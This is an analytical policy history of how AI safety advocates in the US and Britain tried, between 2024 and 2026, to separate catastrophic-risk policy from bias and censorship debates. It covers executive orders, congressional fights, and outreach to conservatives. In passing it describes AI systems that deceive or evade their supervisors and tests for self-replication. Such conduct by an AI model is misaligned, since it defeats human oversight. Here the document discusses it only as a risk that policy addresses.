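# How AI Safety Advocates Separated Catastrophic Risk from Censorship in US and British Policy, 2024 to 2026

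## How AI safety policy came to be accused of censorship

Governments, companies and researchers use the term "AI safety" for efforts to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, but they have never agreed on which harms it covers. Some people mean preventing a model from helping a terrorist make a pathogen, while others mean preventing a hiring tool from marking down women or a chatbot from spreading false news about an election. The difference became a partisan issue in the United States in 2024, when leading Republicans began to describe AI safety rules as a way for the government to police speech. From late that year, organisations that worried mainly about mass casualties and uncontrollable systems tried to persuade conservative politicians that their cause was separate from bias rules and content moderation. In 2025, Britain and the United States took "safety" out of the names of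 their AI institutes, and President Trump signed an order against what he called "woke AI".

### Catastrophic risk and AI ethics

Catastrophic risk, in this debate, is the risk that AI contributes to mass casualties or escapes human control. The usual examples are biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and systems that deceive or evade the people who supervise them. Work to reduce the risk consists largely of tests and safeguards for the most capable models. Biologists test whether a model will give dangerous help before it is released, engineers protect the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) from theft, and policy staff argue for rules requiring companies to report the test results. Much of the harm lies in the future, so the case for this work rests on forecasts and laboratory evidence, and sceptics can answer that the harm hasn't happened. In the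 sections that follow, "safety advocates" are the organisations and people whose main policy aim is to reduce this risk.

AI ethics and fairness work deals with harms that people already suffer, including discrimination, misinformation and surveillance. A typical question is whether a lender's model turns down black applicants more often than comparable white ones. The evidence comes mostly from audits of systems in use, and the legal tools come from civil rights and consumer protection law. Part of this work concerns speech, since reducing misinformation or hateful text from a chatbot requires deciding what counts as either. A large part concerns other matters, such as access to housing when software screens tenants' applications.

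A government writing a general policy on AI has practical reasons to cover offensive speech and catastrophic risk in one document. The same few companies build the models, and one agency writes the technical standards. The testing methods also overlap. In red-teaming, where testers play the part of an adversary, the same session can produce both a slur and a recipe for nerve agent.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 combined national security risks and social harms on a large scale. An executive order directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it. In the order's opening paragraph, Biden named fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation in the same sentence as risks to national security (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023). The order's clauses divide roughly as follows (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological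 and nuclear).

| Part of the order | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Bias and content |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Section 2(a): dangers in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure | Section 2(d): "equity and civil rights" |
| Definitions | Section 3(k): models that could ease access to CBRN weapons, power cyberattacks or evade human control | Section 3(d): red-teaming for flaws such as "harmful or discriminatory outputs" |
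| Demands on developers of the largest models | Section 4.2: reports on training, on the protection of weights and on test results | No direct duty |
| Work for agencies | Section 4.4: study of AI-assisted CBRN threats, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Section 4.5: labelling of AI-made content. Section 7: discrimination in criminal justice, benefits, hiring and housing. Section 10.1: safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory" outputs |

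Biden's requirements for the developers themselves concerned security. Under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, he required reports from companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequences. Until NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department) wrote guidance on testing, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of software to influence "real or virtual events". The bias clauses mostly covered how agencies should enforce existing law or run their own systems. Even the clause closest to regulating what a chatbot says, in section 10.1, covered the White House budget office's recommendations to agencies about the government's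 own use of generative AI.

The security clauses and the bias clauses did overlap at one point, which a critic could fairly cite. Once NIST had written its guidance, companies would have to give the government the results of red-team tests based on it, and Biden's definition of red-teaming included looking for discriminatory outputs. The text did not prohibit NIST from adding bias tests to the guidance, and companies would then have had to report the results under a national defence statute.

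NIST also housed the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which tested advanced models and drew up voluntary guidelines. Biden had asked NIST for a companion guide to the risks of generative AI, and in July 2024 NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. It lists twelve risks. Help with CBRN weapons is first, harmful bias sixth, "information integrity" (misinformation and disinformation) eighth and cyberattack ninth. The others include hateful content, privacy, environmental damage and copyright. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* counts more than 200 suggested actions, all voluntary.

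Weapons come first on that list, but the order is not a ranking. The studies that NIST's staff cited had found that language models gave little more help than a search engine in planning a biological attack. The staff also left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, so the twelve risks do not include a system that evades human control, one of the three dangers in Biden's definition. The profile was mainly a guide to present harms. A Republican who opened it in the summer of 2024 to learn which risks concerned NIST, the home of the AI Safety Institute, would have found a good deal on bias and stereotyping.

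### Senator Cruz and the Republican platform

The charge of censorship is older than Biden's order. It grew out of the dispute over social media, in which Republicans accused federal agencies of pressuring platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The journalist Michael Shellenberger extended the charge to AI in Senate testimony in September 2023, six weeks before the order. Shellenberger (2023) described a "Censorship Industrial Complex" of agencies and contractors, asked why parts of the government had promoted AI for online censorship, and said that many of the people raising the alarm about deepfakes also wanted more control over social media.

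In that version, AI is the censor's tool. Five months later Greg Lukianoff, the president of the free-speech group FIRE, presented AI to a House subcommittee as the target of official censorship. FIRE's *Greg Lukianoff testifies before Congress on ‘chilling threat’ to free speech* (2024) gives his subject as the danger that AI and its regulation pose to free speech and to the creation of knowledge. The shift matters for safety advocates because someone who objects only to AI-powered moderation of Facebook posts has no reason to oppose a rule about testing models, while someone who regards a model's output as speech may well oppose it.

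By July 2024 the complaint was in the Republican platform. The party promised to repeal Biden's order on the ground that it hinders innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology", as quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The party did not separately address the order's clauses on pathogens and cyberattacks.

On 31 July the Senate Commerce Committee took up the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill to establish US AISI in law. Without it, the next president could close the institute at will. Maria Cantwell, the committee's Democratic chair, had written the bill with Todd Young, a Republican, and its other sponsors included the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed it that week. Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the committee, opposed it and proposed amendments.

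According to the newsletter Transformer, the equity amendment would have told the President to issue a directive forbidding any federal action, rule or guidance under which AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way" or developers should "conduct disparate impact or equity assessments". (A disparate impact assessment checks whether a rule that looks neutral falls harder on one group than on another.) MeriTalk reported that the White House science office would issue the directive, and that agencies' AI policies could not include guidance that one race or sex is inherently superior or that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. The committee accepted this amendment but rejected others that Cruz had hoped would remove parts of Biden's order. It then approved the bill by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. Congress did not enact the bill.

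By these accounts, the amendment left the bill's provisions for testing models alone. A committee under a Democratic chair had approved both an AI safety institute and a ban on equity guidance, which is roughly the separation that safety advocates would later recommend to Republicans. Cruz, who wrote the amendment, was not won over. In one sentence of his opening statement, which the Senate Commerce Committee's Republicans published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he mocked a new bureaucracy that would protect the public from disinformation, bias, climate change and the annihilation of the human race. He called the existential dangers "theoretical". When he attacked NIST's profile, MeriTalk quotes him as naming the risks of misinformation, environmental impacts and bias, but not weapons, which NIST had listed first.

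Cruz also accused AI companies of exaggerating the power of their products, placing former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauding those rules, which burden their smaller competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture. Advocates who drop bias from their agenda answer the complaint about speech but not the one about capture. They may even strengthen the second complaint, because the alarming claims that Cruz thought self-serving are now their whole agenda. Cruz did concede that some risks were real enough to guard against now, citing deepfake pornography and cybersecurity.

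Shared vocabulary also made it harder to separate catastrophic risk from AI bias. In 2025 Cruz, by then chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that had received federal grants for work on AI. In the letter, which appears in the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he put "safety" in quotation marks and treated the group's membership of US AISI's consortium, a body of outside organisations, as part of a plan to police speech. He complained that the group had promoted state laws against AI bias "with the goal of preventing 'catastrophic events'". If laws on bias are also presented as a way to prevent catastrophes, a politician who dislikes those laws has good reason to distrust talk of catastrophic risk.

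### "Censorship's Next Frontier"

The fullest statement of the charge was "Censorship's Next Frontier", a report published on 18 December 2024, six weeks after Trump's election victory. It came from the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee and its Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government, which had heard from Lukianoff. In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican on the subcommittee, presents the report as the sequel to an interim report of February 2024 on grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF). She writes that the foundation had paid for censorship tools and that the government now wanted to control AI itself.

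The argument is that people will increasingly learn and express themselves through AI, so whoever governs what AI systems produce will govern much of public speech. On this view, federal officials already showed that they want such power when the NSF gave universities and non-profits multi-million-dollar grants for tools to restrict online speech "at scale" and tried to hide its part in them. The Biden administration then pressed AI developers to reduce bias and promote equity, with NIST's profile as part of the evidence, and worked with foreign governments that were regulating AI with similar aims. Regulation gives officials leverage, and developers who fear them will suppress lawful speech to avoid trouble. The conclusion is that Congress should keep the government out of private decisions about misinformation and bias in AI, stop funding research that serves censorship, and avoid needless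 regulation that gives officials coercive power.

The NSF grants are the most concrete example, and they do concern speech. But they paid for tools that use AI to moderate what people post, which is different from a rule about what an AI model may do. If the committee has its facts right, the grants are evidence about the intentions of some officials, but not about tests for catastrophic risks, such as whether a model will help someone produce anthrax.

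NIST's profile is better evidence for the committee's accusation, because its entries on hateful content, bias and information integrity concern what a model tells people, and people disagree about what is "disparaging or stereotyping". The profile was voluntary, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in a critique of an AI bill in Congress that a voluntary standard can become mandatory in effect once government purchasing, liability law or business partners expect it, and that developers then narrow the range of lawful speech they treat as safe. Biden's order provided a route through government purchasing, because the recommendations under section 10.1 were also to cover AI that agencies bought from vendors. So on bias and misinformation, the committee had at least an arguable case that official advice could change what chatbots said.

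The complaint about equity only partly concerns speech. "Algorithmic discrimination" includes a chatbot's remarks about history, but in Biden's order it mostly referred to decisions about people in sentencing, welfare benefits, tenant screening and mortgages. Someone can think the rules on these decisions are too heavy without thinking they censor anyone.

None of these examples involves a weapon, a cyberattack or a system out of control. The order's clauses on pathogens, DNA orders and the theft of model weights do, but they have no obvious bearing on anyone's opinions. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen is arguably withholding speech. In its critique, Cato would let the bill suppress content for "limited, enumerated catastrophic harms" and asks for neutrality about content everywhere else. A strict free-speech position is therefore compatible with much catastrophic-risk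 policy, if the list of harms is short and closed.

The committee's examples concerned speech, but it warned against regulation that gives officials leverage, and a duty to report tests for bioweapons gives them some. Extending the argument from speech to weapons requires assuming that an agency created for security will drift into policing opinion. A Senate Commerce Committee document makes this claim, citing the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as a precedent. According to the document, Congress created CISA with wide support in both parties to protect national security, but under Biden it became an "unaccountable censorship agency", and members should remember this when someone proposes a new agency for AI. This has some force as a warning about institutions, although the evidence is a single, disputed case. It also bears directly on what safety advocates were about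 to try, because a politician who believes this account of CISA will not be reassured by a security mandate alone and will want to know what keeps the new agency to it.

Not all House Republicans shared this view, so safety advocates had more than one Republican audience. One day before the Judiciary report, a bipartisan House task force on AI, chaired by Republican Jay Obernolte of California, had published its own 273-page report. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) describes that report as guidance and policy proposals centred on the global race for leadership in AI.

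### The Trump administration's first weeks

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to a note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The revocation covered the whole order, including its clauses on biosecurity and equity. Three days later he signed a replacement. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) aims for American leadership in AI and makes this conditional on systems that are "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The Associated Press noted, in a report carried by Fortune (2025), that Trump did not name the existing policies that were supposedly holding AI back. Section 5 of the order, in the Federal Register (2025), told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, including a guideline on DNA screening and one on fair lending.

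The order left unclear what the administration thought of catastrophic risk, and it gave safety advocates an awkward opening. Trump had objected to one kind of bias and wanted AI developers to act on it, but he had said nothing against tests for weapons.

On 11 February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance was blunter in his address to the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he told the assembled governments. His subject was AI opportunity. He promised that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of authoritarian censorship, and he joked about the ahistorical pictures Google's Gemini had produced the year before. He also shared Cruz's suspicion about motive, saying that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, one should ask whether the public or the incumbent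 would benefit.

He also said, in passing, that not every safety concern should be abandoned. He spent part of the speech on hostile states that use AI for surveillance and censorship, and on the need to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. Many safety advocates then took a similar approach, the security framing, which presents AI risk as a matter of weapons, hostile states and stolen models and leaves out social harm.

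Advocates who framed AI safety as a security issue still had to decide what to do about bias, the subject that had made the word "safety" suspect. They handled it in three ways, for which this report uses its own terms: omission, disavowal and adoption. In omission, a group leaves bias out, for example by writing to the White House about bioweapons and stolen model weights without mentioning discrimination. In disavowal, an advocate says outright that safety is not about bias, for example by assuring a conservative audience that testing a model for dangerous capabilities has nothing to do with policing its opinions. In adoption, an advocate treats "ideological bias" as a safety concern in its own right, arguing that if a chatbot has a political slant nobody chose, its makers do not control it.

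## Two direct appeals to conservatives, by AE Studio and Geoffrey Miller

The clearest disavowal came within two weeks of the 2024 election, from AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does research on alignment (getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend). Its staff had spent the previous months talking to Republicans about catastrophic risk in case Trump won. They argued that America could win the race to advanced AI by making it safe. *Making a conservative case for alignment* (November 2024), posted on LessWrong, a forum where many safety advocates debate, described this pitch and urged other organisations to copy it. Ten months later Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, told a conference of nationalists and religious conservatives that nobody could win the race and that the people building AI were their enemies.

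### AE Studio's briefings

AE Studio had surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists earlier in 2024. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members work on AI risk. More than 98% of respondents described themselves as something other than conservative. The post gives no sample size, and the respondents were not a random sample of the field, but a better sample would be very unlikely to find a large share of conservatives. Hardly any of the people working on AI risk were Republicans, and Republicans were about to control the White House and both houses of Congress.

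AE Studio says it briefed representatives of the House AI task force, senior congressional staff and researchers at influential think tanks, but it doesn't name any of them or say how many there were. Its staff began with how the technology works, explaining that even developers can't say what goes on inside their models, and that models improve predictably as companies add computing power and data, a pattern known as scaling laws. The firm says this was what alarmed people. Its staff then gave examples of weak security at the leading AI companies and of Chinese theft of intellectual property.

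AE Studio waited to make its proposals until its listeners understood the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. It reports that they then began to suggest their own measures, such as more money for US AISI and Pentagon planning for AGI. When they asked how anyone would solve alignment, the firm proposed a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with public and private funding.

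It called all this conservative in the plain sense of the word, since conservatives want to preserve what a civilisation has built and human extinction would end all of that. It invoked Herman Kahn, the RAND Corporation strategist who insisted in the 1950s on thinking through nuclear war when most people preferred not to. It also assured conservatives that they need not slow AI down or restrict open-source models.

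AE Studio mentioned bias only to distance itself from the issue. It contrasted its approach with "less serious attempts to just make AI woke or regulate away innovation". It wrote that the left had too often conflated existential risk with concerns about bias, and that the right was now in danger of dismissing all of AI safety as "woke AI" posturing. In a reply to a reader, it went further and accused the left of smuggling social progressivism into the subject.

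Biden's order combined the two subjects but did not confuse them, since it mostly addressed them in separate clauses. The accusation better fits Kamala Harris, who as vice-president had applied the word "existential" to deepfakes and facial recognition. AE Studio said both that discrimination and bioweapons call for different tests and that work on discrimination is unserious, but the first claim does not require the second.

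The evidence that any of this worked comes from AE Studio itself, which reports no bill, no appropriation and no politician who changed position. Congressional staff are usually polite to visitors, so a friendly reception is weak evidence of persuasion. The firm also had a financial interest, because it wanted the government to fund "neglected approaches" to alignment, meaning unconventional research that few others pursue, and AE Studio does this kind of research. To its credit, it discloses this in a footnote, adding that it had been reluctant to ask until people advised it to be more direct. Even so, the request fits Cruz's suspicion that people raise alarm about AI to serve their own interests.

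A month later, Jon Askonas, a politics professor at the Catholic University of America with good Republican connections, offered an outside view. In a conversation of 16 December 2024, which Timothy B. Lee published as *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era*, he guessed how someone like Vance would rank the threats from AI. China would come first, censorship second and the economy third, with perhaps a few others ahead of "AI safety". Existential risk, he said, was not a compelling reason to do anything in Washington. Askonas counted himself among the opponents of AI safety policy, so he too had reasons to see things this way. Still, the two accounts are compatible, because a good briefing can frighten a staffer without changing his employer's priorities.

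If Askonas is right that censorship worries Republicans more than catastrophe does, an advocate who says that safety has nothing to do with speech removes an objection but doesn't give them a reason to act. AE Studio hoped that Trump and people close to him would supply the reason. It noted that Trump had called advanced AI frightening, that his daughter Ivanka had praised *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays forecasting AGI within years, and that Elon Musk, who had long worried about AI, would have influence. It admitted that these people were erratic. Vance's speech in Paris three months later gave that hope little support.

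### Dean Ball and the search for Republican sponsors

AE Studio believed Republicans might be the better party for this work, and drew on the writing of Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. In *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, written just after the election, Ball accused the Biden administration of "everything is everything" liberalism, in which each policy becomes a chance to advance all the others. His example was a programme to build semiconductor factories that also had to serve the climate, racial justice and union jobs. Ball thought this slowed the government down and turned technical questions into cultural ones.

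Ball's main example was NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the general guide to which NIST added a generative AI profile in July 2024. The framework sorted bias into systemic, statistical and human-cognitive kinds, and advised developers and corporate users to consult trade associations, environmental groups, affected communities and others about equity and the planet before releasing or adopting a system. Ball accepted this as voluntary advice but objected to legislators citing the framework in state AI bills, sometimes as the minimum standard for compliance. He thought such documents had turned many Republicans against AI safety, and that those who saw it as a progressive cause or a new form of censorship were "not wholly wrong".

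Ball believed that Republicans would be less prone to the habit. He drew on the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins, who describe the Democratic Party as a coalition of social groups seeking specific policies, and the Republican Party as the vehicle of an ideological movement united by broad values. A Republican president would therefore not need to add a clause for each constituency. He could hire good technical people and let them study catastrophic risk and work with the companies. Ball wanted research rather than strict regulation because he considered the risk still mostly theoretical. He said he was describing an opportunity rather than making a prediction.

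This explains fairly well why Biden's documents covered so much. It is less convincing about Republicans, because a party can attach broad values to every subject as easily as the demands of interest groups. Cruz had attached a ban on equity guidance to a bill about testing models, and Trump soon made freedom from "ideological bias" a condition of American leadership in AI.

In the December conversation, Ball asked Askonas about a version of his idea: whether safety research could be narrowed to making AI systems controllable, perhaps under the name "AI security". Askonas liked the idea and told Lee and Ball that NIST and the National Science Foundation could usefully support such work. But he distinguished getting a system to do what its user tells it from controlling AI as a technology through rules about who may develop what, and he called the prospect of such rules terrifying. Much catastrophic-risk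 policy consists of rules of this kind, from reporting duties to limits on training. This suggests that dropping bias from safety research could win Republican support for the research without changing the argument about regulation.

Some safety advocates blamed their own side's choice of allies. A veteran of the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that had drafted a model AI safety bill, argued in 2025 that advocates should have insisted on sponsors from both parties for everything they endorsed. An executive order can't meet that standard. The veteran argued that working through Biden's White House had made later legislation harder to pass and had done little for safety, since a company could report alarming test results and still release the model. Another participant in the discussion defended Biden's order, arguing that Congress was unlikely to act soon and that a company that must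 report bad results has a reason to avoid them.

The bill to establish US AISI is a small test of this advice. It had sponsors from both parties, including three Republicans, but did not become law, so bipartisan sponsorship is evidently not enough to pass a bill. A law would, however, have been harder to undo than Biden's order.

### Miller at the National Conservatism conference

One reader complained that AE Studio's post about conservatives never mentioned Christianity. The firm replied that it was addressing officials and thinkers in Washington, who are not typical conservatives. Geoffrey Miller's *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025) describes a conference where priests, ministers and rabbis gave benedictions, and where he thought most of the roughly 1,200 people registered would have called themselves Christian. The attendees also had access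 to power. Speakers at the conference, held in Washington in early September 2025, included the Director of National Intelligence, the head of the White House budget office and three senators, and Vance had made his name partly through speeches at earlier conferences.

Miller argued in his talk that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than all of humanity, would be ruinous for survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He put the chance of extinction well above 50% but discussed it only briefly, because he had found that many people thought the danger too speculative or distant to worry about. For most of the talk, he assumed that humanity would survive and asked what the industry's best case would look like to a conservative.

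Miller said that superintelligent tutors would teach children the secular and globalist values of the San Francisco Bay Area. He compared AIs to immigrants who would pour across the country's "digital borders", never assimilate, take every job and leave families living on welfare paid for by AI companies. He also predicted that young people would prefer artificial lovers to spouses. He described AI developers as atheists with a god-shaped hole in their souls and said they were building an idol. Askonas had made a similar point nine months earlier, when he told Lee that serious Christians were troubled less by the technology than by its makers' talk of summoning a machine god.

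Miller adopted the concern about bias in his passage on tutors. Advocates who adopt it usually treat a political slant as a loss of control, but Miller feared that the companies would have too much control over what children learn.

Miller asked for a worldwide shutdown of work on superintelligence, through strict regulation, treaties and moral stigma. He said the audience should treat developers of superintelligence as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". He made an exception for narrow tools and gave the example of Keeper, a matchmaking company where he is chief science adviser.

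Miller thought the talk had gone well, citing good questions and an interview for Steve Bannon's programme, *War Room*. The Verge's report, *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025), opens with Miller taking the microphone to berate the chief technology officer of Palantir, a data company, and telling him that the AI industry shared "virtually no ideological overlap" with the movement. But most of the speakers who touched on the subject were already suspicious of the technology firms, and populists had helped to defeat a ban on state AI laws two months before. Bannon drew applause in the closing session for saying that he did not want Silicon Valley making decisions for Americans. Miller's audience already disliked the industry for other reasons, and he may have added the risk of extinction to them.

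### The dispute on the forums

Excerpts from The Verge's report appeared on LessWrong before Miller posted his text, and they started an argument. One reader asked whether safety advocates really had to ally with these people. Another said yes, comparing it to America's alliance with the Soviet Union. When someone described Miller as a member of the community in good standing, Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, disagreed. He wrote that he liked some of Miller's work, but that Miller had broken too many norms of reasonable discourse, especially on Twitter. Miller answered that Twitter is a place for influence and persuasion, which safety advocates badly need, and that he wrote differently for different audiences.

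Habryka then called Miller overly aggressive even by the standards of Twitter. Miller, writing just after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, replied that shooting people is aggression and posting strong opinions isn't. Habryka had also accused Miller of calling for violence. When Miller denied it, Habryka said he couldn't find a specific example and apologised in case he was wrong. A third participant pointed out that Habryka himself swore at people online.

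If stigma is the main weapon, harsh language is part of the strategy. Kaj Sotala objected to that language in a comment under Miller's text. He had expected to applaud an attempt to find common ground with conservatives, but found Miller demonising everyone connected with AI, including much of the safety community. Miller had listed "Rationalists", the community around LessWrong, among the people who treat superintelligence as a god. Sotala thought that anyone persuaded by the talk would then discount the people who had done the most work on the problem. Miller replied that treaties and regulation wouldn't suffice, that ostracism was the main form of social power available, and that technical safety work was often a cover for companies racing ahead.

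I think Sotala makes the stronger case in this exchange, at least about coalitions. Many rationalists also want to stop superintelligence, and Miller needs people who can explain to a senator what a ban should cover.

Other critics doubted that the alliance would last. One argued that many of the complaints at the conference were about chatbots that disagreed with conservatives, and that a company could satisfy those people by building a chatbot that agreed with them. He also thought the movement was loyal to Trump, so much of the opposition would vanish if Trump told it to. Miller asked how many Trump supporters the critic had talked to. That was a fair question, since the critic was relying on press quotations, but it doesn't refute his argument. A defender of the alliance said he'd be content if conservatives opposed building AGI for any reason. That is good enough for a single vote in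 Congress, but Miller's worldwide ban would need decades of support and an agreement with China, and another critic observed that some nationalists want to leave even the United Nations.

### Whether "beat China" speeds up the race

Askonas had told Lee that limits on AI do better in Washington when their supporters tie them to the threat from China. The objection is that such arguments feed the fear that drives the AI race. An official convinced that AGI will determine which country dominates the century may well overlook the safety concerns and conclude that America should build it faster.

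AE Studio answered that being first is not enough, because an AGI that nobody controls would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one. It argued that the country must therefore lead in safety as well as capability. Whether a government can do both at full speed depends on what researchers call the alignment tax, the extra resources needed to build an aligned system instead of an equally capable unaligned one. AE Studio hoped the tax would be negative, with safety techniques that also make systems more useful. This mattered because it predicted that the incoming government would not tolerate a significant positive tax.

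A commenter attacked this at length. Part of his case was about definitions. Take the lowest cost of building any system at a given level of capability, and the lowest cost of building an aligned one. Since aligned systems are among the systems in the first calculation, the difference can't be less than zero:

tax = (lowest cost of an aligned system) − (lowest cost of any system) ≥ 0

AE Studio could reply that it only meant an improvement on what companies do now. The commenter's other point is harder to answer. Today's alignment work improves products largely because it makes models able to behave as users wish. A system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe will already have that ability, and the problem will be whether it is inclined to behave that way. Nobody has shown that work on that inclination will pay for itself. The commenter expected that governments would have to slow AI down,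 and offered odds of at least ten to one that Republicans would accept a significant alignment tax before researchers found a negative one for such systems. If he is right, AE Studio was giving policymakers false reassurance.

The Manhattan Project proposal has a similar weakness. A sympathetic reader asked what would stop a safety programme from turning into a capabilities programme if the government put a hawk in charge. The original project offers little reassurance, since it began out of fear of a German bomb and continued after Germany had surrendered. Askonas said he no longer knew what people meant by an AI Manhattan Project, which could be anything from generous public funding to locking up the best scientists in secret.

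One commenter defended the China argument by noting that Reagan, a hawk, negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union. The commenter argued that tough leaders will sign agreements that serve American interests and that inspectors can verify. Another replied that the Soviet Union was liberalising and collapsing at the time, while China is not.

The objection applies more strongly to some requests than others. Protecting model weights from Chinese spies slows a rival without requiring America to speed up, but a crash programme to lead in both capability and safety does require America to speed up. Chip export restrictions are a harder case, because Askonas argued that they force Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and so build up the industry Washington wants to hold back.

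Miller avoided the problem by arguing that no country would benefit from building superintelligence. In an ordinary arms race, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. But if any superintelligence would destroy or displace its makers, a country gains nothing by building one in secret, and both sides prefer to stop. This reasoning holds as long as both governments believe the premise. A government that thinks it has a decent chance of keeping control still has a reason to race. AE Studio had been telling Republicans that America could have that chance, so the two appeals undercut each other when the same politicians hear both.

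### Sincerity and partisanship

AE Studio was candid about its approach, publishing all of it on an open forum, but knew that it could look like an act. It reported that Republicans were receptive when its staff came across as "authentically in-group", warned others against feigning allegiance, and wanted more genuine conservatives to do this outreach. Few were available, since its own survey found that conservatives made up less than 2% of the community.

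Miller has a stronger claim to sincerity. He calls himself a conservative in academia and the safety community, where that is unpopular. His claim is weaker on religion. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether he really opposed atheism and transhumanism (the use of technology to take people beyond their natural limits), and said it would be manipulative to pretend. Miller answered that he had been an atheist for decades and was now an agnostic, that he didn't mind modest genetic selection, and that he objected to people who want machines to replace humanity. His position is coherent, but his audience had heard him call AI developers apostates to "our faith", and few of them would have guessed that he was an agnostic who accepted some genetic selection.

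The charge of partisanship is separate, because even a sincere appeal can tie a cause to one party. One commenter told AE Studio that any mention of ideology, even the word "conservative" in the title of its appeal, invited polarisation, and that good apolitical arguments would serve whoever was in power. The firm replied that polarisation had already begun, citing a recent letter that asked OpenAI about its safety procedures and was signed by five Democrats and no Republicans. The letter also shows the risk of disavowing the left, because those Democrats were asking about the subject AE Studio wanted politicians to take up, while the firm was telling conservatives that the left had muddled it.

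*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, another forum essay, uses climate change as a warning. Environmentalists had a nearly universal message, but the industries that stood to lose spent decades presenting it as a left-wing cause, and activists helped them by taking positions on many other issues. The essay advises safety organisations to stay nonpartisan and their public figures to keep unrelated opinions to themselves. It also advises the movement to cultivate champions in both parties and give each side its own reasons to care. AE Studio's appeal to national strength follows this advice, but its remarks about the left do not. Miller's talk follows almost none of it. He tied AI risk to immigration, welfare and religion, and ended by calling the developers "our political enemies".

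A commenter on the same essay thought that courting Republicans was the mistake. He argued that "beat China" rhetoric on the right did more to advance the arms race than safety, and that safety researchers who avoided the left had ended up working for the companies they should have opposed. The reply was that Republicans would hold the White House until after the 2028 election, and that some of them, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, were already worried about AI.

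That is a good reason to talk to Republicans, but it doesn't show that advocates must disparage work on bias to get a hearing. The best evidence that they should say something about it comes from a reader of AE Studio's post, a sceptic about AI doom who votes for conservatives. He named two obstacles, disbelief in the danger and the association with the left, and said that to people like him "alignment" sounded like aligning AI with left-wing companies instead of its users. He is only one reader, and he was asking for reassurance about whom the technology would serve. AE Studio says the Republicans it briefed were alarmed to hear how little anyone understands about these models, and that poor security and Chinese theft made the matter urgent.

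## What safety groups asked of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan

In order 14179, Trump told his advisers to produce an AI Action Plan within 180 days. In February 2025, between AE Studio's briefings and Miller's speech, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public for written comments on the plan. It received more than 10,000 by the 15 March deadline. The commenters were all answering the same question for the same readers, so their ways of handling bias are easier to compare than those in speeches to different audiences.

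### Americans for Responsible Innovation leaves bias out

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a Washington advocacy group, arranged its 26 recommendations under the three goals Trump had set in his order: national security, human flourishing and economic competitiveness. It left out his sentence about ideological bias. It warned that careless development could help terrorists start a pandemic or destroy infrastructure with cyberattacks. None of its recommendations deals with discrimination or content moderation.

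It first asked the administration to empower US AISI to protect national security. The institute would regularly assess what the most advanced models could do in biology and cybersecurity, and would test foreign models such as the Chinese DeepSeek R1 to show how far ahead America was. It would report its findings to the National Security Council and OSTP, whose staff a Republican White House trusts. This was a narrower job than the one Biden's officials had given NIST.

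The second recommendation was that federal contracts require developers of state-of-the-art models to demonstrate robust safeguards against helping anyone build biological or other weapons of mass destruction. The main attraction is that a president can impose this requirement without Congress, but a company can escape it by giving up its government business.

The third request was to maintain and strengthen a federal framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which OSTP had issued under Biden. Someone who has a pathogen's genetic sequence still has to order the DNA from a supplier or make it on a benchtop machine. Under the framework, suppliers check customers' identities and compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences, so that they can report suspicious cases to the FBI. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted lighter checks for trusted laboratories and heavier ones for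 risky orders, as banks do with their customers, and wanted the government to update the list as AI uncovered new dangers. Screening works even when a model's own safeguards have failed. Because it doesn't restrict what a model may say, it is probably the hardest measure in the comments to describe as censorship.

The group also asked for a confidential, voluntary channel for companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models, and protection for employees who report dangerous activities. It came closest to disavowal when it asked for more money for US AISI and called trustworthy AI "a nonpartisan research goal".

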